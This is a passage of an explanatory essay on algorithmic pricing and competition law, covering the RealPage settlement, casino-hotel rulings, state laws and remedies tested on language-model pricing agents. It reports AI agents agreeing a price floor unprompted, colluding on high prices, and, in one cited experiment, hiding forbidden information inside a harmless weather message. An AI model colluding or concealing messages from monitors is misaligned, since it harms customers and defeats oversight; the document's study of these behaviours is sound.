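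A depot whose software loses its connection can safely stay open at the last posted fee, because the cost of storing a pallet rarely changes much in an afternoon. The keepers lacked that option on 12 March 2020, when a bot that left its last bid standing could have paid far too much for ether.

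## What competition law and market rules can do

Circuit breakers and price bands can limit sudden price movements, but they don't correct a price that is steadily too high. Competition law covers only part of that problem, because its main prohibition applies to agreements, not high prices. Sellers generally don't break the law when their software reaches a high price without any contact between them, even though agreeing on the same price by email would be illegal.

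### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) that a violation always requires some form of agreement, such as a "meeting of minds". European and British law also forbid concerted practices, in which rivals knowingly coordinate without a full agreement, for example by telling each other their plans.

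Two depots that both charge €10 have not broken the law just by charging the same fee, since each may be watching the other's price. American plaintiffs without direct proof of an agreement also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or behaviour that would be against a seller's own interest if it were acting alone. A half-empty depot might show such behaviour if it raised its fee with no reason to expect its neighbour to follow.

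The rule also reflects the limits of what a court can order. A judge can order two depots to stop exchanging messages, but can hardly order one to ignore a fee posted across the road, or to cut its own fee when it expects its neighbour to match the cut within minutes. The American lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that judges who tried to ban firms from taking account of their rivals' prices and likely responses would end up regulating prices.

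Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States whatever its benefits. For most other restraints, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. These cases take longer and are easier for defendants to defend. Much of the argument over pricing software is about which of these tests applies.

### Software that carries out an agreement

In the simplest case, people agree on prices and then automate the agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), published in March by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry this out. This is easy to automate because an undercutting rule needs only one exception, for the other member of the cartel. The CMA calls such conduct "unambiguously illegal". In the United States, the poster seller David Topkins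 pleaded guilty over a similar scheme in 2015.

It matters more for autonomous agents whether the law also covers agreements that no person asked for, such as the $2.15 price floor in Vending-Bench Arena. European law probably does. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's control, so a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software. It is less clear how an American court would find a meeting of minds between two programs whose owners knew nothing about the agreement. A regulator would also have difficulty finding anyone to fine if a depot had no owner.

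The Arena agents negotiated in plain English, which also made the evidence easy to find. But the CMA points to an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

### RealPage and the rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products collected private data such as signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and used them to recommend rents to competing landlords.

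The department alleged that the software was also biased towards high rents. It calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' data, but treated only the floor as binding. Suppose the floor for a flat is $1,900 and the ceiling is $2,100. If the model calculates $1,800, the software recommends $1,900, but if the model calculates $2,200, the software still recommends $2,200. The two recommendations average $2,050, which is $50 more than the average of the model's own figures.

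Under the settlement of 24 November 2025, RealPage must change both the data and the design:

- When it calculates a rent, the software may use only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Its existing models may not separate these data by areas smaller than a state, and new models may not separate them by region at all.
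- Limits on price changes must be the same in both directions, and each landlord must choose its own.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations. It also may not artificially lower the number of flats a property aims to let, which would be a form of capacity withholding.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department may inspect the code. The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reports for the Associated Press.

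Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* reports that a federal judge signed off on the deal in May 2026. (MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as preliminary in its summary, despite the headline.)

The Department of Justice has since proposed terms for Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, in its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July. The terms would bar Willow Bridge from training its own pricing software on outsiders' private data, however old. But it could instead use any product that meets the RealPage terms, so the stricter rule is easy to avoid.

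Other RealPage cases were at different stages in early November 2026. On 15 October a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements under which 41 landlords, who deny breaking the law, will pay renters $359.9 million. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, presents this as the end of the lawsuit, but Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that RealPage is not part of the settlements and that the case against it continues. The Oregon Attorney General's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026) announced in October that a judge had refused to dismiss the claims that Oregon and eight other states are still pursuing. In Washington, DC, a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. None of these developments is a ruling that the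 software broke the law.

*RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, by the law firm Taft, concludes that landlords can continue mostly as before. That probably understates the change for landlords who relied on competitors' current leases. The larger limitation is that the terms do not cover public prices. German petrol stations and Amazon sellers can see their rivals' prices, so a ban on sharing private data would have changed little in either market.

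### Two rulings on casino hotels

American appeals courts have reached opposite results in two cases about hotel software from the same company, Cendyn. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim by guests of Las Vegas casino hotels. Baker McKenzie's *Ninth Circuit on algorithmic pricing* (2025) summarises the ruling as holding that competitors do not break the law merely by independently using similar pricing tools. The court refused to rehear the case in December, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

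On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar claim by guests against casino hotels in Atlantic City. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The guests allege that the hotels sent current, private room prices and occupancy figures to Cendyn's program, which combined them to recommend rates. They also allege that Cendyn's clients charged the recommended rate 90% of the time.

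The guests describe this as a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with Cendyn as the hub and the hotels as the spokes. To prove this kind of price-fixing, plaintiffs must also show a "rim", an agreement among the hotels. The lower court found none in the complaint. The Third Circuit held that the alleged facts were enough to support such an agreement, though the guests still have to prove them.

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Las Vegas guests dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing* explains, so the Ninth Circuit decided only whether the hotels' separate licences restrained trade. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Bea wrote for the court that an agreement among the hotels to follow a third party's recommendations would "undoubtedly" be illegal.

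Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among judges that a claim can go forward if plaintiffs allege that rivals gave private data to a supplier that pooled it, and fails otherwise. Under that test, two depots could probably use the same repricing program safely if each relied only on its own records and posted fees. They would take a serious risk if both gave the program their bookings for next week and let it set both fees.

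### State laws

Some states have passed laws without waiting for the courts. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers pricing tools that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data, including public data. It forbids using such a tool as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the tool's prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

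New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers a narrower market but is stricter. It bans landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords to make its recommendations, even if the landlords had no contact with each other. RealPage challenged the law in court in November 2025, arguing that it restricts free speech. New Jersey also passed a law on rent-setting software in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*.

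Neither New York's ban nor New Jersey's rent law would affect a depot. California's law could, if neighbouring depots used the same tool.

### Announcing prices in public

Rivals can also coordinate through public announcements. Container shipping lines used to announce general rate increases several weeks before they were due. They usually gave only the amount of the increase and not the full price, so customers learned much less from the announcements than competitors did. The European Commission was concerned that a line could announce an increase, see whether its rivals did the same, and adjust or drop its plan if they did not.

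The Commission closed the case in July 2016 without finding that anyone had broken the law. Fourteen shipping lines instead made binding commitments for three years from December 2016. They would announce full prices with their main components, no more than 31 days before the prices took effect, and would treat them as maximum prices. The commitments made the announcements more useful to customers but did not remove every signal, because a line could still charge less than it had announced.

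This case comes from real freight markets, but the remedy would work less well against fast software, because an agent that reprices every minute does not need to announce anything. Like the Amazon sellers that reset their prices at night, it can raise its actual fee when it has almost no customers to lose and check whether its competitor follows.

### Agents that reach high prices alone

If programs raise prices without exchanging messages, sharing private data or using a common supplier, there may be no agreement to prove. The Justice Department has taken a broad view of what counts as an agreement, which Crowell & Moring describe as requiring no backroom deal or direct communication between competitors. But the RealPage case relied on a common supplier and private data, and two Q-learning sellers have neither.

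Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can open a market investigation and remedy harmful coordination without deciding whether the firms had a tacit or explicit understanding. The European Commission considered a comparable power in 2020 but did not pursue it in that form, so its 2023 guidelines help mainly when there is an agreement or concerted practice to attribute to a firm.

Those who think existing law leaves a gap can point to the German petrol stations. Margins there rose without direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or supplier, and higher margins cost drivers the same whether or not the managers spoke to each other.

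The case against broad rules is also strong. Market prices on Amazon fell after sellers adopted repricers, and a ban on software that reacts to rivals would have blocked both those cuts and the resets that raised prices. The Third Circuit cites a finding by Miklós-Thal and Tucker that better demand forecasts can make sellers more tempted to undercut, because a price cut gains most when customers are willing to pay a lot. The CMA says automated pricing can also lower costs and help new firms enter a market. Rules aimed at a particular harmful mechanism avoid some of this damage, though each has drawbacks.

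### Auditing prices for missed profits

Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed in 2024 that regulators audit a seller's pricing data instead of looking for an agreement. The audit applies the no-swap-regret standard described earlier, so a seller fails if it keeps missing easy profits, whatever the reason.

Two of Calvano and colleagues' sellers that settled at a price of 1.78 would fail the audit, because each could have earned more by charging 1.62. The auditor would not need to determine whether the threat of punishment or poor learning had kept the price up. But the main evidence for this approach is mathematical, and no regulator is known to have tested it on a real market.

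The audit's result also depends on each seller's costs. If both depots charge €10 and have a variable cost of €4, either could almost double its profit by charging €9.99, so both fail the audit. But if a depot claims that each space costs it €9.99, undercutting appears to earn it nothing, and it passes. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges this weakness and suggests limiting the costs a seller can claim to a reasonable range.

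A regret audit can also miss the price leadership that Brown and MacKay describe. In the earlier example, the slow shop charged €15 and its fast rival €14.25. If the rival's price had stayed there, the slow shop would have earned only 0.4% more by charging about €14.06, a gap too small for most audits to detect. The test would also flag honest sellers with bad software. And it would require firms to behave as if their rivals would never react, which is close to the kind of order that Turner thought courts should not give.

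### Rewarding the seller that cuts its price

A marketplace can change how much a seller gains from cutting its price. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied rules under which the marketplace shows customers the offers of sellers that cut their prices and hides some of the others. Under the stronger version, a seller that has cut its price keeps the better position until it raises the price again or a rival undercuts it by a wide margin.

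Suppose the two depots are charging €10 on such a marketplace and the margin is €2. One cuts its fee to €9.99 and gets the only visible listing. To win the customers back, its rival has to charge less than €7.99, whereas €9.98 would be enough without the rule. A cartel member therefore gains more by cheating, and if the rival does undercut it, customers get a large price cut at once. The rule would also discourage resets, since a seller that returned to a high price would lose its position.

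In simulations with Q-learning sellers, Johnson and colleagues found that such rules could help customers, but that the gains might depend on the rules taking past prices into account and favouring one seller over another. The rules also reduce customers' choice. Some customers may be willing to pay 20 cents more to use a depot beside the motorway, but they cannot choose it if the marketplace hides it. A marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may also have little incentive to push prices down.

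### Limiting data and speed

Limits on data are meant to make rivals harder to monitor. Keppo and colleagues' simulations, in which prices fell when one seller saw less of its rival's past prices, support this approach. The limits also make pricing less accurate, especially for small or new sellers with few records of their own. The RealPage settlement makes an exception for owners with less than two years of suitable data, for whom the software may use another owner's records from a different metropolitan area.

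Limits on how often firms can change prices make price cuts last longer. In the earlier petrol example, a one-cent price cut earned a station at most 21 cents extra before software matched it. If both stations could change their prices only once a day, at the same moment, the cut would earn €60. Brown and MacKay estimate that online prices would be lower if all retailers repriced at the same time, which gives some support for such a rule, though the estimate depends on their model.

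Since 2011, Austria has let petrol stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time. This protects drivers from sudden increases, but it does not stop software from matching a cut within minutes, which is the most likely reason German margins rose. Limiting cuts as well would address that, but it would also stop sellers from clearing perishable stock or filling a truck that is about to leave. Depots would lose less from such a limit, because the cost of storing a pallet changes slowly.

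### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies on language-model sellers in the market that Fish and colleagues used. Both sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and received a prompt from the original study, either the one about protecting profit or the one that mentioned undercutting.

One remedy simply added a warning to the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. Another left the prompt alone and reduced the profit that each seller saw:

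reported profit = actual profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

The chance of detection rose with the average price. If a seller earns 30 in a period, has built up an overcharge of 70 and faces a 2% chance of detection, it loses 2% of 70, or 1.40, which is about 5% of its profit. This kind of penalty comes from a 2005 model by Harrington. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price, but a fixed fine does not, because it is the same however much the cartel overcharges.

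The last remedy added a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47, the original competitive price. The table shows the language models' average prices over the last 50 periods.

| Remedy | Prompt that protects profit | Prompt that mentions undercutting | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

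The warning is easy to add, and the CMA likewise advises firms to consider explicit instructions against collusion. But under the profit-protecting prompt, prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs with the warning, compared with three of seven with the penalty. The sellers seem to have learned only that high prices earned less, as their notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator behind the penalty.

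Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from a single model, with only seven runs for each combination. The statistical tests also compare the two prompts rather than prices with and without a remedy, so the ranking of the remedies is tentative.

The penalty would be much harder to apply outside a simulation. A real cartel pays damages in one sum years later, and an agent that sees only its last 100 periods might never connect the damages with its prices. The regulator would also have to know the competitive price. If it used variable cost instead, it would penalise depots that charge only enough above that cost to cover their rent.

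Adding a competitor avoids that calculation, but somebody has to pay for a real depot with storage space. Part of its effect is ordinary competition, since simply having a third seller lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.38. The language models set prices below even that level, which helps customers at first but could drive out depots with high fixed costs, leaving fewer competitors than before.
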